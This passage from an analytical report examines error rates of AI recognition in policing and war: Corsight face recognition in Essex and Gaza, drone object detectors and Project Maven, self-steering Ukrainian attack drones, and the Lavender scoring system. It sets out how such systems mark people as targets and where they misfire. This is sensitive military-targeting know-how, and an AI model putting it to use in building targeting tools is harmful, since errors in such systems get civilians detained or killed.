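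Several things could explain the gap. The Cambridge research ran from January to June 2025, so it may have tested an older version of the software than the laboratory did. It also used a live system, whereas the laboratory replayed saved video of people walking in bright sunshine. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that conditions on the day affected recognition in both studies, and that Corsight changed its software after the Cambridge results. Nobody has shown how much each factor contributed. A force planning a deployment therefore has reason to expect that the software may find nine in ten wanted people or only five, depending on conditions that a single test won't reveal.

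False matches in Chelmsford were rare. The system misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. It was also more likely to recognise Black participants correctly than other participants. One possible explanation is that the software tends to give Black faces higher similarity scores, so a single threshold would produce more correct matches and more false ones for Black people.

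Essex Police stopped using the system in August 2025 and resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that, by summer, the system had scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts without a false match. At the laboratory's expected rates, that many scans would have caused about 60 false alerts with 18,000 faces on the list, or about six with 1,800. Essex may use a short list or a better version of the software. The laboratory's estimate also depends heavily on the woman who set off five of the seven false alerts, and an ordinary crowd may contain few people like her. Whatever the reason, a good test on 400 volunteers evidently doesn't establish the false positive rate in the street to within a factor of ten.

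The force had earlier made a more basic mistake when it said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat different groups fairly. That figure came from the test of NEC's NeoFace, which uses a different scale. When Computer Weekly asked about this, the force didn't comment on why it was relying on tests of another company's algorithm. The product names also differ, with the laboratory calling the software it tested Apollo 4 and Corsight AI's announcement calling the system Fortify.

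### Gaza

The Israeli military turned to Corsight after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Intelligence officers told The New York Times that they first used face recognition to look for Israeli hostages and then, as the ground offensive advanced, increasingly to look for anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. Unit 8200, part of military intelligence, helped run the programme. Soldiers entering Gaza carried cameras equipped with the technology, and cameras at checkpoints scanned the faces of people fleeing along the main roads.

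Other observers support parts of this account. On 23 November 2023, the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers were ordering displaced people to show their identity cards and undergo what looked like a face scan. In her article for the Lieber Institute, Andersin adds that the research group Forensic Architecture has identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled cameras. She argues that people had no real chance to refuse, since soldiers reportedly used gunfire to move the crowds through.

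One officer told The New York Times that Corsight's software worked poorly with grainy footage and partly hidden faces. When the army used it to identify Israelis killed on 7 October, it did not always work on people with facial injuries. The software also wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants.

Officers therefore added Google Photos, a free service for storing and sorting pictures. They uploaded a database of known people and used the service to search for the same faces in other images. One officer said that Google matched faces better than other technology when only a small part of the face was visible. The military also kept Corsight because it could customise that software.

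The army declined to discuss its activities in Gaza, but a spokesman said it carries out necessary security and intelligence operations while making significant efforts to limit harm to uninvolved people. Corsight did not comment. A Google spokesman said Google Photos does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs. This is consistent with the officers' account, in which the army supplied the identities and used Google's product only to find similar faces.

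Nobody has published an error rate for either product in Gaza. The officers said the programme had picked out hundreds of Palestinians, but not how many it had picked out wrongly or which version of Corsight's software they had used. The National Physical Laboratory tested Apollo 4 more than two years after the programme began, so the 89% true positive rate it measured is weak evidence of how accurate the soldiers' software was in November 2023.

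It is unclear what the officers meant by an error. The New York Times describes false positives in Gaza as cases in which a person was "mistakenly identified as being connected to Hamas". That wording covers two failures: the software may match a passer-by to the face of a wanted person, or it may correctly recognise someone whom the army should never have put on its list. Biometric Update's *Wars prompt questions for facial recognition providers, and obscure the answers* also raises the question of whether the technology or frightened neighbours misidentified people. Soldiers asked Palestinian prisoners to name people in their communities who they thought belonged to Hamas, then searched for those people in the hope of getting more intelligence. One officer said that the guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad.

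The cameras correctly recognised the poet Mosab Abu Toha, but he was detained because he had been wrongly listed. While he waited handcuffed under a tent with several dozen other men, he heard someone say that the army had used a "new technology" on the group. He attributes his release to a campaign by journalists at The New Yorker, to which he contributes, and at other publications. Most people detained in Gaza have no journalists campaigning for them, so the known cases are a poor guide to the number of such mistakes.

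### Faces from drones

The officers said the Israeli military used Corsight and Google Photos together to pick known faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. They said the programme was meant to find hostages and to detain fighters for questioning. They did not describe an armed drone that recognised a person's face and attacked on that basis.

Corsight's website says that its software needs less than half of a face to be visible. In March 2024 the company's president, Robert Watts, wrote on LinkedIn that the software could cope with "extreme angles, (even from drones,) darkness, poor quality". The officer had watched it struggle in much the same conditions, with grainy and obscured faces. Software can be said to "work" on a drone picture if it sometimes finds the right person, so a buyer would need the miss rate and the false positive rate to know whether it is good enough. In the aerial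 and long-range tests of the US BRIAR programme, a strong research system missed about half of the people on a short list.

Andersin is concerned with how a match is used afterwards. Soldiers who detain someone because of a false match can still discover the mistake by talking to him, but if the match goes into a system that nominates targets, the next person to act on it may never see his face.

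### From a London street to a war

London and Gaza differ in almost every respect that affects how often a system is wrong and what happens next.

| | London | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Mostly on vans, facing people who walk towards them | At checkpoints, in soldiers' hands and on drones |
| Source of the watchlist | People wanted by police or courts, or under court conditions | Suspected members of armed groups, some named by prisoners, and hostages |
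| Size of the watchlist | About 15,000 to 19,000 faces | Unpublished |
| Time to check | Minutes, with the person present | Half an hour before soldiers called Abu Toha's name, then two days of interrogation |
| Cost of a false alert or a wrong listing | Usually a short conversation; 30 minutes and a threat of arrest for Shaun Thompson | Detention and, by Abu Toha's account, beating |
| Error figures | Published by the force | None |

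London's rate of one false alert in 300,000 faces applies to one product at one threshold, with a watchlist of a certain length and cameras that specialists have adjusted. Changing any of these can change the rate a lot. When the National Physical Laboratory lowered the threshold on Corsight's software from 55 to 45, false alerts rose from seven to 48, while the share of people correctly recognised rose by only 4.5 percentage points. Police have reason to avoid lowering the threshold like this, since a wrong stop damages public trust and may lead to a court case. An army looking for hostages, or for men it believes took part in a massacre, might well accept more false alerts in order to find more of them.

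The rate of false alerts depends on who is in the crowd as well as on the software's settings. In Gaza, most passers-by share their origins with the people on the watchlist, which makes false matches more likely than in London, where crowds are more mixed. An army in Gaza could therefore expect more false alerts per passer-by than police in London, even with the same software and threshold. How many more is unknown, because no independent laboratory has tested these products with a Palestinian crowd and a Palestinian watchlist.

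The London results matter for judging what happened in Gaza because they show that live face recognition can work in a crowd. At a checkpoint, people walk slowly past a fixed camera, often one at a time, and soldiers can order them to look up. These conditions are much closer to those at a police van than to those for a drone, and may produce even better pictures than the van gets. With recent software, good stored photos and a strict threshold, false matches at a checkpoint could be rare. The London figures don't show that false matches would be rare with grainy drone footage or a watchlist built from old or blurred images.

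If matching at checkpoints works well, most civilians detained there by mistake will be people whom the software correctly matched to a watchlist they should not have been on. A better algorithm would find more of them. Their safety depends on how people are put on the list and how easily they can get off it.

Matches are also harder to check in war. When London officers doubt an alert, they can compare the two pictures, check the person's documents and let the person go, and the mistake goes into a public log. In Gaza, a man may tell his interrogators that he has no connection with Hamas, but a Hamas member might say the same. Unless other evidence proves him right, the army has no reason to record an error, so a low count of known mistakes would be poor evidence that the system makes few.

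## Detecting people, vehicles and weapons from the air

Faces in drone images are usually too small or too steeply angled to match against a watchlist, so armies mostly search aerial images for bodies, vehicles and weapons. Public tests measure how often software finds a person in such images, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it can tell a fighter from anyone else.

### How a detector works

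A detector typically starts by shrinking the frame to a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels. A neural network then proposes boxes across the picture and scores each one for every label it has learned. The software discards boxes that score below a set threshold. Several boxes usually remain around each object, so many detectors keep the one with the highest score and delete those that overlap it heavily. In a crowd, this can delete the box around a person standing close behind another.

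Shrinking the frame also removes detail. Reducing a full HD frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 shrinks a person from 30 pixels tall to 10. Operators can instead cut the frame into tiles and search each one at full size, but that takes computing power that a small drone may lack.

To test a detector, people draw boxes around the real objects by hand, and the testers compare the two sets:

overlap = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by at least one of them

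A detection usually counts as correct if its label is right and the overlap is at least 0.5. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. In a hypothetical example, a drone films a street with five people in it, and the detector returns six boxes labelled "person".

| Confidence | What is in the box | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | A woman in the road | Correct | 100% | 20% |
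| 0.81 | A man by a wall | Correct | 100% | 40% |
| 0.74 | A water tank on a roof | False | 67% | 40% |
| 0.60 | A boy in the shade | Correct | 75% | 60% |
| 0.41 | Two people side by side | False | 60% | 60% |
| 0.30 | A shadow | False | 50% | 60% |

The fifth box covers two people, but it overlaps each of them by less than half, so it counts as a false detection and both people count as missed. At a threshold of 0.30, precision is 50% and recall is 60%. At 0.80, precision is 100%, but the detector finds only two of the five people.

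Average precision (AP) combines the results at all thresholds into one number. For each person the detector finds, testers take its best precision at that level of recall or higher. They enter zero for each person it never finds, then average the values. Here the average is (100 + 100 + 75 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5, or 55%. A stricter version averages the results for ten overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95.

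AP is useful for ranking detectors, but an AP of 55% doesn't mean that the detector finds 55% of people or that 55% of its boxes are right. Inaccurate boxes also lower AP, especially on small objects. If a box is four pixels too far to one side of a person 10 pixels wide, the overlap is 0.43 and the detection fails. The same error on a person 100 pixels wide leaves an overlap of 0.92.

Object detection has no natural equivalent of the false positive identification rate, which divides false matches by the number of face searches for people who aren't on a watchlist. Testers can't count all the places in a picture where there is no person, so they usually report the share of detections that are wrong. That share depends on what is in view. Over an hour of empty rooftops, every detection of a person would be wrong, however well the detector had done in a test.

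### Recent results

The best-known public collection of drone images, VisDrone, shows streets and countryside around 14 Chinese cities from heights of 30 to 100 metres. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, one standard detector scored about half as well on VisDrone as on ordinary photos taken from the ground. Detectors trained on VisDrone still score low on it. One reached an average precision of 42.1% in *Visual Prototype Conditioned Focal Region Generation for UAV-Based Object Detection* (2026), which rose to 43.3% when the researchers added artificial training images.

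Military footage is scarcer. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used 80 videos of people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles from a European defence project. The footage isn't public, so none of the eight families of detectors tested could have trained on it. RT-DETR had the best average precision (AP) on the aerial footage, 27.1%, after extra training on aerial images from VisDrone. Without that training, it scored 17.5%. But the same training reduced its score on ground-level footage from 26.9% to 18.9%.

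Object size mattered even more. On the stricter measure, a larger version of RT-DETR scored 54.9% on objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels and 7.7% on those smaller than 32 by 32. No model reached 10% on small objects filmed from the air. Some of the failures were harmless, because human labellers had included a tank's gun barrel in the box and the software had not. The aerial footage also came from a single site in France. The models were ready-made and had no military training, which Liezenga and colleagues conclude is still crucial. An army that can train models on its own footage should therefore do better.

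Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors let a user type in what to look for. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five of them on 3,592 aerial and satellite images containing 86,558 labelled objects. The best one found 21,408 of the objects (25% recall) and produced 47,058 false detections (31% precision). Another reached 93% precision when each prompt began with "Aerial view of", but it found only 2.3% of the objects.

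Much of the error came from the labels. One detector had to choose among 80 categories, including similar ones such as "vehicle", "small car" and "pickup truck". When Tsourveloudis gave it only the categories present in each image, a combined measure of precision and recall rose about 15-fold, though it remained poor. An army could shorten its list of labels in the same way, but its software would still have to distinguish a fighter's pickup truck from a farmer's.

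### New places and new sensors

Domain shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the conditions in which it is used. Few figures on military detectors are public, but several of them show how much domain shift can reduce accuracy.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident, and he blamed the training data. The confidence score therefore gave the operators no warning of the errors. The test was an experiment and involved missiles rather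 than people, although Air Force Times later described the result as accuracy "in real conditions".

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video, and it has since become a targeting system used across the US military. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the system picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice before it sent a message to a rocket launcher.

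The most quoted comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, which attributes the figures to Pentagon data, Maven correctly identified roughly 60% of objects and human analysts 84%, and Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Nordot, citing the same report, says the figures are for identifying a tank and the figure below 30% is for snow. If so, they probably overstate how well Maven finds people, since a tank is much larger and has a distinctive shape. They also don't show how often Maven marked a tank where there was none.

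Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, told The Wire China that algorithms good enough for the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, puts their earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70%. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The software could not recognise objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off. Scores recovered after the companies retrained their algorithms on new satellite images, but that took time, and a city may come under attack in the first days of a war, before retraining is finished.

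Manson also said that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy because it had no baseline for human performance, so the 84% may come from a single trial. A per-image comparison also leaves out the software's main attraction, its ability to search far more territory than people can. If it searches a hundred times as many images, it may find more real tanks than the analysts do but also produce many more false detections.

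These figures are old, and the Pentagon has not published a newer comparison. Ukraine's defence ministry has more recently said that its own system, which analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month, identifies about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Großwald's *Britain Gains Access to Ukraine's Battlefield-AI Corpus* points out that the claim is unaudited and comes from an interested party. The ministry can't count well-hidden targets that nobody ever found, so the true share is probably lower. The figure also doesn't measure false alarms.

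### What a city hides

The US surveillance system Gorgon Stare could watch a 10-by-10-kilometre area from an altitude of 7 kilometres. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* reports that it captured 1.8 billion pixels per frame and describes this as enough to monitor any person or vehicle in a city. Spread evenly over 100 square kilometres, that is 18 pixels per square metre. A standing adult seen from directly above covers perhaps 0.15 square metres, or about three pixels. That may be enough to follow a moving dot along a street, but not to see what the person is wearing or carrying.

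Drones flying lower capture more detail but cover less of the city at once, and buildings block more of their view. A camera pointed straight down captures narrow streets but shows little of each person except the head and shoulders. A slanted view shows more of the body, but walls and other people get in the way. No camera shows people indoors, where many civilians are during bombardment.

Shadow, smoke and rubble make detection harder, but public tests rarely include them. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) imitated some difficult conditions by altering 1,700 drone pictures of military scenes. Light fog and blur produced the lowest precision (62%) and recall (56%) of the four conditions they tested, but the second-highest AP, so whether fog appears to be a problem depends on the measure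 used. They made their "night vision" images by turning ordinary pictures grey, brightening them and tinting them green. These images scored higher than the plain grey ones, but this is weak evidence of how well detection works in real darkness.

The thermal images were simulated too. Software coloured the bright parts of each picture as hot, so a white shirt would look warmer than a running engine in the shade. Real thermal cameras record heat, and a city contains many warm things besides people, including engines, generators, cooking fires, and walls and rubble that stay warm after sunset. On a hot day the ground may be close to skin temperature, which makes people hard to distinguish from it.

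Thermal detectors can also fail when the camera changes. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested software that looks for drones in the sky, which is a simpler background than a street. On one collection of recordings, 3% of the software's detections were false when it had trained on that collection, and 76% were false when it had trained on another. Even when it had trained on the same collection, the software missed more than half of the targets at the threshold the researchers chose.

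In video, tracking software links the boxes around detected objects from one frame to the next by comparing their positions and appearance. If two men cross paths or walk under the same awning, the software may swap their identities. An analyst with good evidence against one man would then be following the other, and nothing on the screen would show the mistake.

How often this happens over a crowded city is unknown, but a related test suggests that people seen from above are hard to tell apart. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) measured how often software could match a person seen from a drone with the same person seen from the ground. The software ranked the correct person first 36% of the time with the drone at 10 metres, and 15.9% of the time at 15 metres. Tracking is easier because it compares frames taken moments apart by the same camera, but military drones fly much higher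 than 15 metres.

### Telling a fighter from a civilian

A detector can apply only the labels in its training data. Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles into one class because the public data they trained on had no military labels, and they note that a human operator would have to judge the threat. Shuvo and colleagues used pictures with seven labels, including "soldier" and "vehicle" but not "civilian". A detector trained on these pictures can only label a farmer as a soldier or leave him unmarked, and the published scores don't show how often it would do either.

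A visible weapon is the most obvious clue that someone is a combatant. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a system that labelled anyone with a gun a probable terrorist and anyone without one a civilian. The paper acknowledges that the system did not yet separate armed servicemen from unknown armed people. Its rule would also mislabel an armed policeman or a shepherd with a gun to guard his flock as a probable terrorist, and a commander carrying only a radio as a civilian.

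Weapons are also hard to see. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists the reasons in ordinary surveillance footage: guns are small, the picture is often poor, the light changes, and other objects look similar. These problems are worse from the air. A rifle is about 90 centimetres long and a few centimetres thick. In an image with 15-centimetre pixels, it would be about six pixels long and less than one wide, and so would a spade, a crutch or a length of pipe. A low drone with one-centimetre pixels could show the outline, but even then a television camera on a man's shoulder may look like a rocket launcher. Software can also miss real weapons. A 2023 poster from UNSW, an Australian university, reports that image recognition sometimes fails when soldiers paint their weapons in unusual colours.

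Clothing helps only if fighters wear uniforms and nobody else wears anything similar, but police, guards and rescue workers often wear similar clothing. Behaviour is even more ambiguous. Someone digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or repairing a water pipe, and a group of men running from a building may have fired a rocket from it or may fear it is about to be hit.

*Eye in the Sky* (2018) describes an attempt to recognise violence from a drone. Twenty-five young volunteers acted out punching, kicking, stabbing, strangling and shooting while a drone filmed them from heights of 2 to 8 metres. Almost half of the people in the pictures were acting out violence. On a real street hardly anyone is violent, and most people who raise an arm or bend over somebody are doing something harmless.

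No public aerial test appears to measure how well software makes the most important distinction, between fighters and civilians. Such a test would need footage of both groups in the same streets and similar clothes, with some of the civilians carrying tools or cameras, and reliable information about who was who. Without it, an army can say how often its software finds a person with a long object, but not how often that person is a fighter.

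### Surrender and injury

Fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected from attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the common objection that autonomous weapons can't recognise the subtle cues involved. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) gives the difficult example of a weapon that would have to use drone images to tell a wounded soldier on the ground from one lying in ambush. Detecting the soldier may be easier than making that distinction, since a person lying down covers more pixels from above than one who is standing.

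*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more optimistic, describing the recognition of protected symbols and basic signs of surrender as tasks that range from easy to difficult "but not impossible". It shows a standard detector marking the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military hospital. Such software is well suited to detecting large painted symbols, but the paper gives no error rate for this example, and wounded people in a city usually have no such symbol on them.

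The closest public tests of detecting injured people from the air come from rescue work. *Estimation of Human Condition at Disaster Site Using Aerial Drone Images* (2023) used drone videos of about 20 extras dressed as office workers, runners, firefighters and others. The videos were labelled "safe", "evacuation", "call for help" and "emergency". Actors in a rescue video have no reason to hide or keep still. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) combines drone video with wearable sensors to help medics assess battlefield casualties. The team had so few realistic examples of injured people that they used software to generate more. The sensors may make up for some of the video's weakness, but enemy soldiers and passing civilians would not be wearing them.

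### Drones that steer themselves

In Ukraine, some attack drones now use object recognition to steer themselves over the last part of the flight, when jamming might cut the link to their pilots. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes one, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot flies it towards a target and selects the target on a screen. Once the drone locks on, its onboard computer can take control for the last 500 metres. The head of the test team said the drone recognises vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects, and that a human always selects the target.

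In the demonstration, the drone locked onto an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The software followed the car, as intended, but the pilot alone has to judge whether a vehicle is a legitimate target. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a child walks up to the car in that time and jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call the drone off.

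Ihor Matviyuk, who runs another Ukrainian drone company, Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to the operator to avoid hitting civilians. His figure, like the ministry's 70%, concerns missed targets. Neither he nor the team at The Fourth Law said how often a drone endangers civilians by locking onto a civilian vehicle or jumping from the chosen target to something similar beside it.

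*Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade uses a drone called Bumblebee that can work with or without a pilot. It also reports that a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and that an analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen the target itself. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) adds that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. These findings come from one side in the war. Such code can show what a drone was looking for, but not how often it selects the wrong target, or whether its operators would have considered hitting a petrol station a mistake.

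More training data should reduce some of these errors. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that Ukraine would let companies train targeting software on millions of drone videos, including strikes and targets taking evasive action. Software trained mainly on front-line footage would still be subject to domain shift in a city, where most vehicles are civilian.

### Can better surveillance protect civilians?

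Supporters of aerial surveillance argue that it reveals civilians whom a pilot or artillery crew would never see. A pilot may pass over a street in seconds, and an artillery crew usually can't see it. A drone can watch the same street for hours and record when children leave a school or a family returns to a house.

Software could help analysts use all that footage. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, engineers from Palantir, which makes Maven's main software, describe a tool that detects civilians near a proposed target, even those there only briefly. A targeting officer can confirm or reject each detection before the tool adds it to a check for civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations over Afghanistan, welcomes such tools but doubts they would apply in a war with China, where there would be thousands of targets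 a day.

This argument is strong because it relies on what detectors do best. To warn that people are near a target, software only has to find them, not judge who they are. False alarms are also less harmful here, since mistaking a water tank for a person may delay a strike but won't cause one. An army could therefore set a much lower threshold for finding civilians than for finding targets.

As with phones that have gone dead, the danger is that people are missed, and they tend to be missed together. If a detector found each person 60% of the time and its misses were independent, it would miss all five members of a family about once in 100 times. If the family is in a cellar, it will miss all five every time. A commander who treats an empty screen as evidence that a building is empty could be just as wrong about who is inside as a commander with no drone, but more confident.

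The benefit also depends on how an army uses the time it saves. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help armies harm fewer civilians, but she sees a tension between its speed and the need to assess who is in the area. Better detection can also lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that in the 2019 strike at Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

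## Inferring who is a fighter from phone and behaviour data

Cameras seldom show whether a man without a uniform belongs to an armed group. An army can instead compare the phone, contact and movement records of a whole population with those of known members, and mark the people whose records are most similar. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme tried this with phone records from Pakistan. More has been published about Lavender, the Israeli tool used in Gaza, but most of it comes from six anonymous intelligence officers whose account the Israeli army rejects.

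### From known members to a list of targets

The method has four steps:

1. Analysts pick people they believe to be members of the group, who serve as training examples.
2. They describe every resident by a set of features, such as whom he calls, which chat groups he is in, where he sleeps and how often he changes his phone.
3. Software works out which features are more common among the known members than among everyone else, and gives each resident a score.
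4. Someone sets a threshold, and everybody who scores above it goes on the list.

Two Israeli commanders described such tools before the war. *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that +972 Magazine attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, recommends using "hundreds and thousands" of features, which people choose at first and the software later finds for itself. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the unit's data science centre said his staff ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants and then set a threshold. He said they had used the tool in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. Both men said that people would make the final decision.

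The officers told the magazine that Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Its formula isn't public, but a simple hypothetical example shows how a system could calculate such a score.

| Feature | Known members | Other residents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In contact with a known member | 60% | 6% | 10 |
| Changed phone in the past six months | 40% | 8% | 5 |
| Changed address in the past year | 30% | 5% | 6 |

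If the three features are independent, the software can multiply their ratios, so the combination is 10 × 5 × 6 = 300 times as common among known members as among other residents. A man with all three therefore gets a very high score. The score measures how closely he resembles the training examples, so a score of 80 out of 100 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that he is a fighter.

### How civilians come to resemble fighters

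The labels used to train Lavender are uncertain. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior Hamas members before the war. The training examples therefore probably included too few of the people the army most wanted Lavender to find. A junior fighter who lives with his parents and rarely phones a commander may look more like his neighbours than like the known members. Any undiscovered member would also have counted as an ordinary resident in training, which would have led the software to treat some fighters' habits as normal.

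Another officer doubted that anyone could say where membership in Hamas begins. He asked whether a man counts as a member if he helps the group without a salary, or if he has left it.

Labelling civilians as members in the training data can also endanger other civilians who behave like them. The source who objected to including civil defence workers in Lavender's training data pointed out that the software would then look for people who communicate as they do. A rescue worker calls colleagues at night, travels towards explosions and talks to police and officials. If the software associates this pattern with fighters, it may also mark ambulance drivers and municipal engineers who are not in the training data.

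The officers said the people Lavender wrongly flagged included police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a militant's old phone. Used phones can cause two errors. If the software attaches the old owner's call history to the new owner, it marks the wrong person. If it marks the right person but he has since given his phone away, the army may follow and attack whoever carries it. B. said that targets often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

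War also changes what the features indicate. In the hypothetical table, changing phone and address raises a score 30-fold. Suppose bombing then drives most families from their homes, and fighters and civilians change phones and addresses equally often. Those two features no longer distinguish them, but software trained on pre-war records still multiplies the score by 30. A teacher who has a cousin in Hamas and has fled twice scores 300, when the evidence supports only 10. This domain shift affects almost everyone at once. Retraining on wartime records could correct it, but the army would need reliable new labels during the war.

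Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known members less closely. If 90% of the 10,000 people on a list are fighters, and a lower threshold adds another 10,000 of whom 60% are fighters, precision on the whole list falls to 75%. But for an officer working through the new names, 40% are civilians, compared with 25% of the whole list.

Commanders could also change who counted as a member. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system flagged civil defence workers and police officers, who in his view did not really endanger soldiers. He described constant pressure from above for more targets. Another source said some of those marked were minors, because operatives were usually over 17 but did not have to be.

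### The officers' account of Lavender

In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior militant whom the army was prepared to kill at home even if civilians were there. To designate one, an officer had to cross-check evidence of the man's role, find his address and phone number, and establish when he was at home. A joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, published in April 2024, reported that this was manageable for a few dozen people. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of the group's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank, which meant tens of thousands of people, many of whom it could not name.

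Lavender was an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when, after the sample check, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people, most of them as suspected junior militants.

The only remaining check took about 20 seconds and was meant to confirm that the target was a man. B. said he could often tell from a recording of the voice. The army assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 18 officers a year. An officer could notice if a target's phone had passed to his wife but not if it had passed to his brother,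 and could not tell from the check whether a man was a civilian.

One source who did not object argued that an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander, but that the army should accept the software's margin of error for a junior militant, including the risk of attacking the wrong person. Another source said the army treated mistakes "statistically".

The number of strikes that followed from a Lavender score is unknown. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked, and nobody has published a count of those attacked. B. said that "we took out thousands of people", but the officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. If he was right, most of that bombing happened before the army approved Lavender's lists. Another source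 said that a few weeks into the war, once ground troops had entered Gaza, the army was tracking everyone Lavender had marked.

### What the 10% leaves out

The 10% is the share of people in the sample whom the checkers judged to be wrongly marked, but the magazine describes the checkers' standard in two ways. In one passage, they confirmed "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership in its military wing and could include police and clerks in its government. In another, the remaining 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing "at all".

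The army has not published the exact size of the sample, the threshold in use, who checked it, or how they handled unclear evidence. If the checkers counted every unproven case as a mistake, the 10% error rate could be too high, since some of those people may have been fighters.

The estimated error rate could also be too low, because checkers who relied on the same intelligence as the software would repeat many of its errors. For example, a man marked because he owned a militant's old phone would also have suspicious contacts in the checkers' files. An independent check would need evidence that the software had not used, such as a captured membership roll.

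The army checked the sample in the first two weeks of the war, but families kept fleeing and losing phones for months afterwards. A new sample in December might have given a different result, even at the same threshold.

Finally, the check measured only whether the army had marked the right people, not whether it then attacked those people. If a marked man was a fighter but his brother was carrying his phone, the checkers would still have counted the marking as correct. The share of strikes that killed the intended person could therefore be lower than the list's 90% accuracy.

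### The army's denial

The IDF told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. In an account of its data tools updated in October 2026, the IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that it regularly updates and verifies. It says that being in the database is not sufficient grounds for treating someone as a target, and that such tools make analysts better informed and reduce their errors.

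The two sides disagree about what Lavender does. One side describes a database, which could link a man's phone to his address without scoring him, while the officers describe a system that scores almost everyone. The 2023 lecture supports the officers' account, because a serving commander described software that ranked people by their likeness to militants. But it doesn't prove that this software was Lavender, or that officers later followed its results without checking them.

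Much of the army's reply concerns its rules, which require an analyst to examine each target independently. The officers say the army stopped requiring this for junior targets, so quoting the rules does not settle the matter. Better evidence would be logs of how long analysts spent on each name, which sources they opened and how many names they rejected. If they had rejected a third of the names, it would be hard to argue that they were a rubber stamp.

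The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, introduced their film of the same name, based on testimony from people who took part in the bombing. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Yuval Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation. The IDF replied that nobody could verify the anonymous witnesses' identities or roles, and that only people select and approve strikes. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports a later IDF rebuttal, which added that artificial intelligence "has never independently selected targets". This is consistent with the 2024 account, in which people approved the targets in seconds.

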